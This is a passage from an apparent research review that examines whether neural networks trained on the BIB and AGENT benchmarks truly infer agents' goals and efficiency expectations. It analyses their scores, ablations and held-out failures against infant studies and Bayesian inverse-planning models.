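A model could infer goals on BIB or AGENT without contradicting the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to predict. A BIB model has seen eight trials and has to predict a ninth. Two explanations that fit the first eight equally well may lead to different predictions for the ninth, and the test video can then show which is better.

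The benchmarks also allow far fewer explanations. The designers intend a model to consider goals such as reaching A or reaching B, and to assume that agents usually act sensibly. Under these assumptions, the corridor calculation works. The conjecture about complexity also applies poorly to the benchmarks, since "take the shortest route to the red object" is a very short explanation. The absurd pairs are still only slightly longer, and reversing both signs still fits equally well, so simplicity favours the intended explanation only slightly at best.

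The theorem does limit what a score can show about how a model works internally. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong calls two sets of preferences "prediction-identical" if they predict the same behaviour, and points out that no observation can change their relative probability. Surprise scores likewise can't distinguish between models that make the same predictions. A model might represent the agent as trying and failing to avoid its favourite object. If its predictions matched those of a model with the intended explanation, it would get the same score on every video.

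How much this matters depends on how the model is used. Armstrong is concerned with an AI that acts on the preferences it infers, because a system that tried to satisfy the reversed preferences would do the opposite of what people want. The benchmarks test only predictions, and the two models predict equally well. The nearest-object observer, by contrast, makes wrong predictions on particular videos, so researchers can detect it by testing on those.

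### Efficiency as part of goal inference

In the corridor, an observer that assumed β = 0 learned nothing about the agent's goal. If goal inference depends on an assumption about efficiency, a network that learns to expect efficient action may have learned part of goal inference, so the two explanations of a pass might be compatible.

In the teleological account, efficiency is a strict requirement for attributing a goal. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* adds that the same principle later guides inferences about mental states, so older observers would depend on it too.

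Several findings support a close connection between efficiency and goal attribution. A review, *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, cites studies suggesting that infants of 7 to 12 months may not treat an action as goal-directed if it is inefficient. It also describes an experiment in which infants of 6 to 8 months watched a hand reach for an object. They looked longer when the hand needlessly moved other things out of the way than when the arm bent around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. Schachner and Carey (2013) argue that if a movement is an inefficient way to reach a possible goal, that is evidence against the agent having that goal.

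The same thing happens in a formal model. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) compares two explanations of a path through a gridworld, one with a goal and one without. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes this method as a form of Bayesian inference that gives the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device". One of the simulated systems in the 2018 paper changed targets along the way. Under a model that allowed only one fixed goal, its path looked so inefficient that the device explanation did better.

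Still, to infer a goal, an observer needs only a reliable link between goals and actions. Efficiency is the most obvious candidate but not the only one, so the claim that goal inference requires an efficiency assumption is slightly too strong. In the corridor, β = −1 was as informative as β = 1, although it pointed to the other object. Similarly, an observer who knew that a certain agent always walked along the walls could use this habit to work out where the agent was going.

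Not every expectation of efficient motion can serve as this link. The softmax rule takes a goal as an input, so an observer can use it to predict how the agent would move if it wanted A or if it wanted B, and compare both predictions with what the agent did. The nearest-object observer always treats the nearest object as the target instead of taking a goal as an input, so it cannot infer a goal from a movement.

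A network has acquired part of goal inference if it has learned that an agent that wants an object will take a short route to it, but not if it has learned only that shapes take short routes to nearby objects. The two rules give the same prediction in a scene with a single object, and most of BIB's background episodes have only one goal object.

### Carrying a goal into new surroundings

To show goal inference, a model has to keep a record of what each agent wants and use it where it changes the prediction. Suppose the corridor agent has walked several times to B, which was on its right, and in the next trial B is four steps to its left and A is two steps to its right. A goal-inferring observer predicts a step to the left. The nearest-object observer predicts a step to the right, and so does an observer that expects the agent to repeat its old movement. If an unfamiliar agent appears instead,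 the goal-inferring observer should again give each object a probability of 0.50.

In economics, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) draws a similar distinction between models that summarise past behaviour and models that infer preferences. Models that summarise behaviour do not need to assume that people are rational, but they have trouble predicting the effects of changes that have no close precedent. For example, Denmark's taxes on new cars have long been very high and have varied too little to show directly how people would respond to a much lower rate. One research team assumed that car owners choose rationally, inferred their preferences under the existing tax, and calculated what they would do under other rates.

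Using an inferred goal to predict what an agent will do in new surroundings requires a further assumption about what kinds of goal are possible. Removing a barrier changes which moves the agent can make, and Skalse and Abate prove that rewards inferred under one set of possible moves need not predict the best behaviour under another. For example, the agent might dislike the square where the barrier stood, and its earlier behaviour could not have revealed this because it could never step there. An observer avoids this problem by considering only goals of the form "reach this object", as BIB's designers intend.

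An observer could also predict B in the rearranged corridor without inferring a goal, by remembering that B was the last object the agent touched. The agent's path to B can distinguish these explanations. If the agent reached B only by a pointless detour, the teleological account gives the observer no grounds for treating B as its goal, but an observer relying on memory of contact would still predict B. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* reports evidence that infants connect efficiency with goals. They expected an agent to keep pursuing an object after new objects appeared if its earlier action had been an efficient way to reach that object.

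BIB's efficiency task could include a similar test. After eight trials with one object, the test video would add a second object closer to the agent. A model that had inferred a goal would still predict that the agent would go to the original object, while the nearest-object observer would switch to the new one.

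## Neural networks trained and tested on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Between 2021 and 2024, three research groups published BIB scores for neural networks that had learned about agents only from the background training. The five networks in the main comparison almost always predict an efficient route better than a detour. But four of them do no better than chance at predicting which of two objects an agent will choose.

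### Five networks

Gandhi and colleagues modelled their three networks on the ToMnet. Each combines its summary of the eight familiarisation trials with the current frame of the test video to predict what comes next.

- **BC-MLP** is a behaviour-cloning network, which means it learns to reproduce a demonstrator's moves. It picks moments at random from the familiarisation trials (30 in training, 100 at test), encodes the frame and move at each one, and averages the results. The average contains no information about the order of events. The network then predicts the agent's next move as two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical.
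- **BC-RNN** makes the same kind of prediction, but it reads up to 30 frames of each familiarisation trial in order. It does this with a recurrent network, which updates a running summary at each frame.
- **Video-RNN** also reads the trials in order, but it predicts the whole of the next image, pixel by pixel.

Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Winning Solution of the BIB MVCS Challenge 2022*, replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to combine. Their video transformer, VT, divides each frame into 21 by 21 patches and keeps the three that have changed most since the previous frame. These usually show the agent, because little else moves. VT compares the first frame of the test video with the familiarisation trials, follows the agent's steps so far, and predicts both the agent's next position and the next image. Only the error in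 the predicted position counts as surprise. Hein and Diepold added the image prediction because transformers may otherwise learn to ignore which agent is which.

*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduces the Intuitive Reasoning Network, or IRENE. IRENE uses the layout files that come with BIB's videos to turn each frame into a graph. Each item in the frame becomes a node labelled with its type, position, colour and shape, and links between nodes record spatial relations, such as one item being to the left of another. A graph network condenses each frame, a transformer summarises each familiarisation trial, and a final network predicts the agent's next position. IRENE has an advantage over the other four networks in the comparison because the layout files identify the agent, while the others have to find it among the pixels.

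These networks are small, so their scores can't be used to predict how today's far larger models would do. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) reports 772,162 adjustable parameters for VT and just under a million for each of the two behaviour-cloning networks. IRENE appears to be the latest network with published BIB scores, although newer work such as *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) still cites the benchmark.

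### Scoring by the most surprising step

Using a network's largest error as the measure of its surprise at a whole video works well when a single move shows that the agent is acting unexpectedly. Suppose the error is 0.02 at 29 steps of a video and 0.40 at the one step where the agent turns the wrong way. The average error is only about 0.033, which is lower than the average for an ordinary video with an error of 0.035 at every step. Comparing the largest errors, 0.40 and 0.035, correctly ranks the video with the wrong turn as more surprising.

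A drawback is that longer videos give a network more chances to make one big mistake. In the path control, the inefficient route is also the longer one, so this could raise the score of a network with no expectation about routes. The time control removes this advantage because both routes take equally long.

Unlike Gandhi and colleagues, Hein and Diepold got higher scores on most tasks with the average error than with the largest error. The choice of measure hardly affects the main comparison between efficiency and preference. On the preference task, VT scores 80.8% with the largest error and 82.1% with the average, and IRENE scores 48.5% and 49.6%, according to the appendix to the preprint, *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (2023). The choice matters more on some other tasks. With the average error, IRENE's multi-agent score falls from 74.9% to 63.6%, while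 its score when a barrier blocks the object rises from 83.5% to 99.4%.

The table shows paired accuracy, in per cent, based on the largest error.

| BIB task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | VT | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path control | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Time control | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
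| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Instrumental, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Instrumental, harmless barrier | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 |
| Instrumental, blocking barrier | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

With 1,000 pairs, a network guessing at random would score between about 47% and 53% nineteen times out of twenty. The preference scores of BC-RNN, Video-RNN and IRENE all fall within this range.

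### Efficient routes, but to which object?

All five networks score between 92.8% and 100% on the path and time controls. The preference scores show that three of them can predict an efficient route to an object without any usable record of which object the agent wants, so the control scores alone would overstate how well these networks understand what agents are trying to do.

Video-RNN's results are close to the rough estimates given earlier for the nearest-object observer. It scores 99.2% and 99.9% on the two efficiency controls (the estimate was 100%), 47.6% to 50.3% on the preference, multi-agent and irrational-agent tasks (about 50%), and 74.0% on the inaccessible-goal task (about 75%).

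Gandhi and colleagues also found that, on the preference task, the two recurrent networks predicted a move to the closer object in about 70% of trials. Their predictions in the other 30% do not seem to have followed the agents' preferences. Suppose the preferred object is the closer one in half the trials, and a network predicts the farther object only when the agent prefers it. The network would be right in all of that half and in another 30% of trials, for a total of 80%. The recurrent networks scored about 48%.

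BC-MLP fails differently. It scores 26.3%, far below chance, which means it usually assigns more surprise to the correct outcome. During familiarisation in this task, the agent's preferred object stays in roughly the same part of the grid, and the objects trade places only at test. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that BC-MLP learns a preference for the location, which surprises them because objects in the background training appear in varied positions and the agent still picks the same one. BC-MLP does use the familiarisation trials, but it makes the mistake that Woodward's reaching study was designed to detect.

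### Passing the inaccessible-goal task by hedging

On the inaccessible-goal task, every network scores well above chance, including those that fail the preference task. Stojnic and colleagues suggest that the video network may have learned only that agents move to objects and that barriers block the way. Its prediction error would then be lower when only one object is within reach, because there would be only one likely destination.

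A small calculation shows why this could work for the behaviour-cloning networks, which predict a single move and learn by reducing their squared error. Suppose one object is to the agent's left, at −1, and the other is to its right, at +1. A network that has no idea which one the agent wants should choose the prediction x that minimises the expected error:

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1

The minimum is at x = 0, halfway between the two moves, and the squared error is then 1 whichever way the agent goes. If a barrier encloses one of the objects, the network can predict a move to the other, with an error close to 0. In this task, the expected video has one object within reach and the unexpected video has two. A network that predicted the midpoint whenever both objects were within reach could therefore score 100% without any record of preferences. The earlier estimate of 75% was for an observer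 that always predicts a move to the nearest object.

VT's predictions fit this explanation. Hein and Diepold used entropy to measure how uncertain VT was about the agent's position in the last frame. Average entropy was 0.58 for single-object episodes in the background training, 1.10 with one of two objects within reach, and 1.47 with both within reach. VT was therefore still somewhat undecided when a barrier enclosed one object, and more so when both were within reach. Gandhi and colleagues likewise found that Video-RNN often predicted a move towards the enclosed object, so it had only partly learned the role of barriers.

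### New shapes, a new viewpoint and a fourth baseline

To test whether Video-RNN had memorised how the particular shapes in its training videos move, Gandhi and colleagues used a second evaluation set with new agents and objects. The network scored 98.5% on path control and 96.9% on time control, almost as high as before. Its preference score was 47.4%. What the network learned about efficient routes therefore applies to unfamiliar shapes, which is some evidence that it learned a general rule about movement on this grid.

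Gandhi and colleagues also trained a version of the network on 3D videos of the same kind of scene, viewed at an angle from above. It scored 66.3% on path control, 75.4% on time control and 49.2% on preference. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of predicting movement in depth pixel by pixel. The result shows that training on examples of efficient motion does not guarantee a strong expectation of efficient motion, since the network must also be able to track where the agent is going. It does not show how a network trained on flat videos would perform from a new viewpoint, because this version was trained on 3D videos.

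A fourth baseline did worse on time control, one of the efficiency controls. Gandhi and colleagues trained it by offline reinforcement learning, a method that learns from recorded behaviour and rewards, with a reward based on the agent's distance from the goal. It scored 90.3% on path control but 45.1% on time control. They set it aside because they considered it similar to the behaviour-cloning networks, but those scored 99.1% on time control. Video length is one possible reason for the gap. If this network made large errors mainly on long journeys, or if longer videos simply gave it more chances to make one, it would pass the path control and fail once both routes took the same time.

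### What VT remembers about an agent

VT's score of 80.8% on the preference task shows that a network can learn something about preferences from the background training and use it over longer distances. To find out which parts of the input VT relied on, Hein and Diepold removed them one at a time and measured how its surprise changed.

VT did almost as well with one familiarisation trial as with all eight. It tended to rely on either the agent's first step or its last. In 52.6% of cases, the most influential patch came from the last two frames of the familiarisation trial, when the agent is arriving at the object.

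VT may therefore have learned to record which object the agent reached and predict that the agent will go to that object again. The nearest-object observer keeps no such record of the agent's past behaviour. But recording which object an agent reached does not amount to inferring its goal through the efficiency principle, and the preference task cannot distinguish the two, because its agents take sensible routes.

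VT also seems not to connect the preference with a particular agent. It scored 49.2% on the multi-agent task, which is at chance. A network would score at chance if it predicted that any agent would go to the previously chosen object, because its surprise would be the same for the familiar agent and the newcomer. In 27.9% of cases, VT's predicted image showed the familiar agent when the newcomer was on the screen.

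VT scored 34.1% on the irrational-agent task, but Hein and Diepold found that its average surprise was almost the same for the efficient and inefficient agents. They compared activity inside the network after familiarisation with each agent. The early layers responded differently to the two, but the difference nearly disappeared in later layers. VT therefore ends up treating both agents as efficient. Its errors are slightly larger for the inefficient agent, probably because its training included no such agents. Paired accuracy counts a small difference as fully as a large one, so the score makes VT's reversed expectation look stronger than it is.

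VT's predictions about keys and barriers show most clearly how it exploits its training data. In the background episodes, the key is always right beside the agent, so the agent reaches it in one step. At test, the key was usually far away, but in 47% of cases VT still at least partly predicted that the agent's first step would land on it. VT also tended to predict that the key would vanish after the first step and that the green barrier would vanish near the end of the video, whether or not the agent had used the key. In training, the barrier is always gone by the time the agent reaches its object. VT had learned when these events usually happen but not what causes them, and it still scored 91.9% when the barrier was harmless.

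Hein and Diepold also tested whether linear models could predict the positions of the agent, goal, key and lock from VT's internal activity. Errors were generally smaller in deeper layers, and they conclude that VT implicitly tracks these categories. This is weaker evidence of goal inference than it may seem, because they ran the test on background episodes. Most of these contain only one goal object, so locating the "goal" usually means locating the only object of its kind on the screen.

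### Where IRENE succeeds and VT fails

IRENE scores 74.9% on the multi-agent task and 85.7% on the irrational-agent task, the highest of the five networks on both. VT fails both of these tasks but passes the preference task, which IRENE fails. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that IRENE can connect preferences with specific agents and distinguish rational from irrational agents.

The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with the preference score. If IRENE had learned which object the familiar agent preferred, it should predict that the agent will choose that object in the preference task too. The conclusion could still hold if IRENE encodes both the preferred object and its location. That object stays in roughly the same place during familiarisation in the preference task, so the two cues might cancel out when the objects trade places. In the multi-agent task, by contrast, the objects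 appear all over the grid.

A simplified version of IRENE raises doubts about both conclusions. To find out which information the network needs, Bortoletto and colleagues trained this version on graphs that record direction only between neighbouring items. The agent usually has no neighbours, so the network receives little information about how distant objects and barriers relate to it. It averaged 31.8% on path control and 37.2% on time control (reported in the preprint's appendix), yet scored 98.0% on the multi-agent task and 99.4% on the irrational-agent task.

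A network whose prediction errors are usually larger for the efficient route is very unlikely to have scored 99.4% because it learned that efficient agents stay efficient. It must be responding to some other difference between the two videos in each pair. In the multi-agent task, the agent looks different in the two videos. In the irrational-agent task, the familiarisation trials contain barriers for only one of the two videos. A network whose errors were larger for familiar agents, or after trials with barriers, could pass the corresponding task without having learned anything about preferences or efficiency.

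The full version of IRENE passes the path and time controls, so it may use better information than the simplified version. But its scores on the other two tasks cannot show whether it does, because a network without that information scores even higher on them.

Bortoletto and colleagues also suggest that IRENE relies less than earlier networks on the rule of going straight to the object. They point to its score of 83.5% when a barrier blocks the object, compared with 64.2% for VT. IRENE does seem to have learned something about barriers that the other networks did not. But a network that had learned what the key is for would also predict that an agent will ignore the key when the barrier does not block the object, and IRENE scores 52.4% on those trials.

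### Which training episodes teach efficiency

Bortoletto and colleagues trained IRENE on every combination of the four background tasks, which helps show where its expectations come from. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, from the preprint's appendix.

| Training tasks | Path control | Time control | Irrational agent | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 98.1 | 100.0 | 85.7 | 48.5 |
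| All except single object | 90.8 | 98.3 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Single object only | 98.4 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 49.9 |
| Single object, multiple agents only | 97.3 | 99.9 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Agent-blocked instrumental action only | 89.5 | 94.4 | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| No-navigation preference only | 49.2 | 66.4 | 50.7 | 48.5 |
| Single object and no-navigation preference | 95.2 | 100.0 | 88.2 | 48.5 |

The single-object task is the main source of practice in going around barriers, and training on it alone is enough for near-perfect scores on both efficiency controls. Even without it, IRENE scores 90.8% on path control, because two of the other tasks also show agents heading for the only goal object on the screen.

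A network trained only on the multiple-agent task apparently learns to expect agents to approach objects directly, and applies this expectation to much longer journeys, even though the agents in its training task take only a few steps to a nearby object. Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that such a network fails to learn how agents move, but its path-control score of 97.3% counts against that explanation.

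The exception is the preference task, the only one with two objects to choose between. After training on it alone, the network scores at chance on path control, 66.4% on time control, and 48.5% on the preference test itself. The preference score stays between 46.5% and 49.9% across all fifteen training combinations. IRENE can therefore learn a near-perfect expectation of efficient motion from episodes in which agents never choose between objects, but it never learns to track agents' preferences in a way that works at test.

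The preference episodes have a large effect on the irrational-agent score. Adding them to the single-object task raises it from 66.7% to 88.2%. Combinations that include preference episodes and at least one other task score between 71.1% and 88.2%, while those without them score between 49.1% and 70.0%. This is probably because the preference task is the only background task in which a network has to use the familiarisation trials, so it trains the network to take an agent's history into account in its predictions. None of these episodes contains an inefficient agent, so the network must be using some difference between the two histories that it did not learn from examples of inefficiency.

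### Could distance explain the preference failures?

Gandhi and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation for the recurrent networks' failures. In the background preference task, both objects are very close to the agent, so the trials are short. At test, the objects are farther away, so the trials are longer. The networks may have learned about preferences but been unable to extract them from unusually long sequences.

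Some evidence supports this. Gandhi and colleagues report low errors on the background preference task, and in their examples Video-RNN's prediction favors the preferred object, although it is split between the two objects. VT's success also shows that the background episodes contain enough information to pass. VT relies heavily on the first and last steps of a trial, so the number of steps in between may affect it less.

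Other results suggest that length is not the whole explanation. BC-MLP averages randomly chosen moments instead of reading a sequence, so a longer trial should not overload its memory in the same way, yet it scores 26.3%. When Bortoletto and colleagues replaced IRENE's transformer with a recurrent network, the preference score was about the same, 48.2% compared with 48.5%. This comparison is weaker evidence than BC-MLP's result because transformers can also have trouble with sequences longer than those they trained on.

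BC-RNN also may not have learned preferences in the first place. Gandhi and colleagues report an error of 0.02 for both behaviour-cloning networks on the background preference task. But when Stojnic and colleagues trained the networks again, BC-RNN did about ten times worse than BC-MLP on this task. If their result is more typical, BC-RNN had learned little about preferences that it could apply to longer trials.

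The networks seem to have difficulty combining a record of the agent's choice with the prediction of a longer route. The background episodes never show the two together. Distance alone does not prevent the networks from predicting routes, since all five do well on the efficiency controls with objects that are not right beside the agent. The preference task can also be solved at these distances, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues score 99.7% on it with a model that has planning built in.

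Researchers could test whether distance explains the networks' failures on the preference task by moving the objects gradually farther away and changing nothing else. If a network did well at short range and its score fell steadily with distance, it would have a record of the agent's preferences that it could not use in longer trials. If it failed even at short range whenever the objects traded places, distance would not be the cause. Researchers could also train networks on preference episodes with longer journeys, although a network that then passed might have learned only to predict that the agent will return to the last object it touched.

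## Networks tested on obstacles they were not trained on

BIB's efficiency controls change the layout, but the barriers are of a kind that agents go around in thousands of training episodes. AGENT's obstacles differ in kind as well as position, so Shu and colleagues could set a harder test by leaving one type of situation out of a network's training and then testing the network on it. A network that has learned that agents take the most efficient route their surroundings allow should do well on this test, because the same principle applies to every obstacle, while one that has learned a separate response to each situation should do badly.

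### How ToMnet-G predicts a path

ToMnet-G, the network they tested, extends the ToMnet of Rabinowitz and colleagues with a graph of the scene. The graph represents the agent, the objects and the obstacles as separate nodes, so the network does not have to find a wall among the pixels before predicting how the agent will get past it.

For each familiarisation video, a graph network converts the scene into numbers frame by frame, and a recurrent network summarises the sequence. ToMnet-G pools these summaries into a character embedding, as the original ToMnet did. From the test video it needs only the opening scene. It predicts a small movement, Δx, adds this to the agent's current position, updates the graph and repeats the process until it has a complete path:

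x̂ₜ₊₁ = x̂ₜ + Δx

This step does not check whether the new position is inside a wall, so the network can avoid walls only if it learned to do so during training.

When both videos in a pair open with the same scene, ToMnet-G predicts the same path for both, and the score depends only on which actual path is closer to that prediction. A roughly correct prediction can therefore get full marks, while one that is slightly too far to one side can get none.

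### Five changes to an obstacle

Each of the five action-efficiency trial types changes the obstacle in its own way and defeats a particular shortcut.

| Change at test | Efficient response | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle is gone | Go straight | Expect the agent to repeat its old route |
| The obstacle is out of the way | Go straight | Expect a detour whenever there is an obstacle in the scene |
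| The obstacle is smaller | Get past it with a smaller movement | Expect the same movement for every obstacle |
| The obstacle has a door or a bridge | Use the door or bridge | Expect a detour whenever something lies between agent and object |
| A wall lies across the agent's old path | Take a route that avoids the wall | Expect a straight path whatever is in the way |

In the first four types, the surprising video shows the agent using more effort than it needs. In the fifth, the agent passes straight through a solid wall, which would take less effort if it were possible.

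A network that always expects a straight line would score 100% on four types of trial and 0% on the wall trials, so only the wall trials can be used to detect it. A straight line is the right prediction when the obstacle is gone or out of the way, and nearly right when there is a door or a bridge. With a smaller obstacle, a straight line is still closer to the small movement than to the large one.

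### Scores with and without practice

The table shows ToMnet-G's paired accuracy on action efficiency. Each score for a single left-out type comes from a network trained on the other four.

| Left out of training | Tested on | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five types | 98% |
| One type at a time | The missing type (average) | 66% |
| Smaller obstacle | Smaller obstacle | 45% |
| Path through the wall | Path through the wall | 5% |
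| The whole scenario | All five types | 65% |

ToMnet-G's average of 98% means it did well on all five types. It can therefore learn to handle walls when its training includes these trials, although it is nearly always wrong when they are left out.

AGENT's 480 test pairs cover 13 trial types, an average of about 37 pairs per type. A network that guessed on 37 pairs would score between about 34% and 66% nineteen times out of twenty. The 45% score is therefore within the range expected from guessing, but the 5% score is far too low to be explained by chance.

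Networks trained on four of the five types of change scored about the same on average as a network trained on none of them (66% against 65%). A score of 65% is still above chance, so that network had learned something useful from AGENT's other three scenarios, in which agents also get past obstacles without wasting effort. But most of the gap between 65% and 98% closes only when a network has trained on the type of change it is tested on.

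### Why the network preferred the path through the wall

In 95% of the wall pairs, ToMnet-G's error was larger for the route that avoided the wall than for the path through it. A network with no expectations about routes would have shown this pattern in about 50% of pairs, so ToMnet-G had learned a rule that gave the wrong answer here. The most natural candidate is that agents move in straight lines. In terms of the teleological stance, the network's predictions related the action to the goal but left out the physical constraints.

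However, the path through the wall was also the one the agent had taken during familiarisation. Shu and colleagues describe these trials as ones in which the familiarisation path "violates solidity in test", so ToMnet-G may have predicted that the agent would repeat its earlier path. That seems less likely, because ToMnet-G was trained on the other four trial types, in which agents gave up their old routes when a better one became available.

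Those four types could have taught the network a different rule, though. In each of them, the change makes the agent's trip easier, so the test path is straighter or lower than the familiarisation path. The change makes the trip harder only in the wall trials. A network that had learned to expect either the same path or an easier one would have had no reason to predict a detour absent from the familiarisation video. If the network learned this rule, the 5% partly reflects which examples Shu and colleagues left in the training set, and a few trials with other kinds of new obstacle might have raised it considerably.

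ToMnet-G may even have predicted a detour that was too small. If an agent has to step 2 units to the side to clear a wall and the network predicts a sidestep of 0.9, its prediction at the wall is 0.9 units from the straight path and 1.1 from the path around the wall. The path around the wall is then scored as more surprising. The score therefore cannot establish that the network predicted the straight path through the wall.

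Alternatively, the network may have failed to learn about walls rather than about agents. An observer that expected agents to take the route requiring the least effort, but believed that walls were permeable, would make the same mistake. Children learn that objects are solid from experience with all kinds of objects, whereas ToMnet-G had only AGENT's training trials to learn it from. This could explain the mistake, but it doesn't support the claim that the network had learned the efficiency principle, which is that agents use the means requiring the least effort that their surroundings *allow*.

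Researchers could separate straightness from repetition by making the familiar path a curved one. The agent would first go around a short wall, and the test would lengthen the wall so that the old curve ran into it. A network that expected straight lines and a network that expected repetition would then predict different illegal paths. (BIPaCK, a model with planning and physics built in that Shu and colleagues ran on the same tests, gets its knowledge of solid walls from a physics engine.)

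None of these accounts fits the 45% on smaller obstacles as well. A network that predicted straight paths would have passed those trials. But the 45% comes from a different network, which was trained on the wall trials. Within this scenario, it had seen test agents go straight to the object or make a full detour, but never make less effort for a smaller obstacle. If it predicted a full-sized movement on roughly half the trials and a straight path on the rest, it would score about what ToMnet-G did. That would be consistent with a network that matches movements to obstacles without comparing how much effort the movements take.

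### A hard obstacle that gives away the answer

ToMnet-G's results on goal preferences show a different use of effort. The network scored 100% on both trial types in which a harder obstacle stands in front of the object the agent does not prefer, but 57% and 67% on the two types in which the objects take equal effort to reach.

These scores come from the network trained on all the trial types, including those where only the agent's preference could predict its choice. The network seems to have learned little beyond predicting that the agent would avoid the harder obstacle. An observer that used only this rule, and guessed when the obstacles were equally hard, would average 75% across four equally common trial types.

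The number of training examples may be part of the reason. AGENT has 1,920 training trials, fewer than 150 per type, while BIB's background training has 10,000 preference episodes. But three of the five networks in the BIB comparison still scored at chance on preferences, so more examples might not have been enough.

A more decisive test would put the preferred object behind the harder obstacle, so that the two cues conflict. AGENT has no such trials, so a model can always predict the easier option without being penalized for it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) includes a check of this kind for a model that predicts an agent's destination. When the agent is closest to a place it doesn't much like, the model should still rank the true destination higher. A network that relied on proximity would fail this check.

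### What the adult ratings establish

The adults' ratings cover 240 of AGENT's test trials and support the designers' labels. When ToMnet-G assigns a higher surprise score to a legal detour than to a walk through a wall, its scores therefore differ from people's judgments, and the error is not caused by a quirk in AGENT's hand-written paths.

ToMnet-G's held-out scores are a fairer comparison with the adults' scores than its 98% on action efficiency, because the adults had not trained on hundreds of similar trials that each showed the right outcome. The 98% is above the 91% that individual adults achieved across the four scenarios, but the held-out scores are much lower.

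Shu and colleagues also compared ToMnet-G's accuracy with people's on each trial type. If ToMnet-G judged the videos as people do, it should have been less accurate on the types that people found difficult. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.06, but with only 13 trial types, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6 would be compatible with that result. Adults also did well overall, which probably left few differences between types for the network to match. The correlation therefore doesn't support the idea that ToMnet-G reasons like a person, but it is weak evidence against that idea, much weaker than the held-out failures.

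Adults' agreement doesn't establish why they were surprised. Someone who watches a cone glide through a wall may rate the event 100 out of 100 because solid things cannot do that, without considering the cone's goal. The ratings for the wall trials therefore confirm that the event is odd, but not that it is odd as an inefficient action. Adults can also draw on their understanding of beliefs and desires, and on years of watching cartoons, so we can't infer from their ratings whether an infant would respond in the same way, or would need the efficiency principle to do so.

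### Later tests

Chen, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference of Preference, Knowledge*, tested ToMnet-G on AGENT+, an extended version of AGENT. They write that the network "succeeded on the original AGENT benchmark", which is a fair description of its results when it was trained on every trial type, but not when some types were held out of training.

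AGENT+ adds barriers that can hide an object from the agent. In one kind of trial, the agent sees both objects during familiarisation and chooses one. In another, it sees only one object and goes to that. This second choice is weak evidence of the agent's preference, since it may not have known about the other object. If it switches objects once it can see both, this should be less surprising than a switch by an agent that had seen both from the start. In a third kind, the agent sees both objects before barriers hide one of them, so it still knows about the hidden object when it chooses.

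Chen and colleagues trained ToMnet-G on 360 of these new trials and collected ratings from 84 adults on 24 pairs of videos. The network's surprise was higher for the expected video in 10 of the 24 pairs (41.7%), so its accuracy was 58%. Random guessing would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. The network's accuracy is also close to its 57% and 67% on the original preference trials with equal obstacles.

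They also measured the surprise margin, the difference between the surprise at the two videos in a pair, which paired accuracy does not measure. Adults' margins were smaller when the agent had seen only one object, but ToMnet-G's were not. Across the 24 pairs, ToMnet-G's margins correlated with the adults' at 0.38, compared with 0.85 for an inverse-planning model that represents what the agent can see and what it knows.

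This appears to be the latest published test of ToMnet-G on videos of this kind, and more recent networks have mostly been tested on other tasks. ToMnet-N is a variant of the original ToMnet, and its developers' paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) concludes that the network's performance comes mainly from pattern recognition and not from inferring mental states.

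In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Shify Treger and Shimon Ullman tested whether networks generalise to new actors, using still pictures based on Woodward's reaching study. Living actors, such as a girl, followed an object when it changed places, while lifeless ones, such as a suitcase, returned to the same location. Each sequence first showed how an actor behaved and then presented it with two new objects, so a network could in principle predict a new actor's behaviour from that single example.

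After further training for this harder task, a plain network predicted the direction correctly for 65% of new actors, compared with 50% for guessing. A second network, which also received a label marking each actor as animate or inanimate, reached 100%. The label makes the task much easier because it always indicates which rule the actor follows, so the second network did not need the actor's earlier behaviour. The plain network had to rely on that behaviour and mostly failed to use it, even though every move was a single direct step with no obstacle to plan around.

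## Models with the efficiency assumption built in

BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), the second model that Shu and colleagues tested on AGENT, does not have to learn from the videos that agents save effort, because its designers gave it a planner that does so. It scores 97% on the action-efficiency scenario after training on every trial type, and 95% after training without that scenario. The same change lowered ToMnet-G's score from 98% to 65%. HBToM ("hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind"), which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built for BIB, also has a planner, and both models work by inverse planning.

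### How BIPaCK judges a path

BIPaCK first builds a rough copy of the scene in a physics engine, a program that simulates how solid bodies move and collide. It takes each item's position and approximate size from AGENT's depth images and its maps of which pixels belong to which item.

In this copy, a planner looks for the path that leaves the agent best off:

Γ̂ = argmax over Γ of [ R(g) − C(Γ) ]

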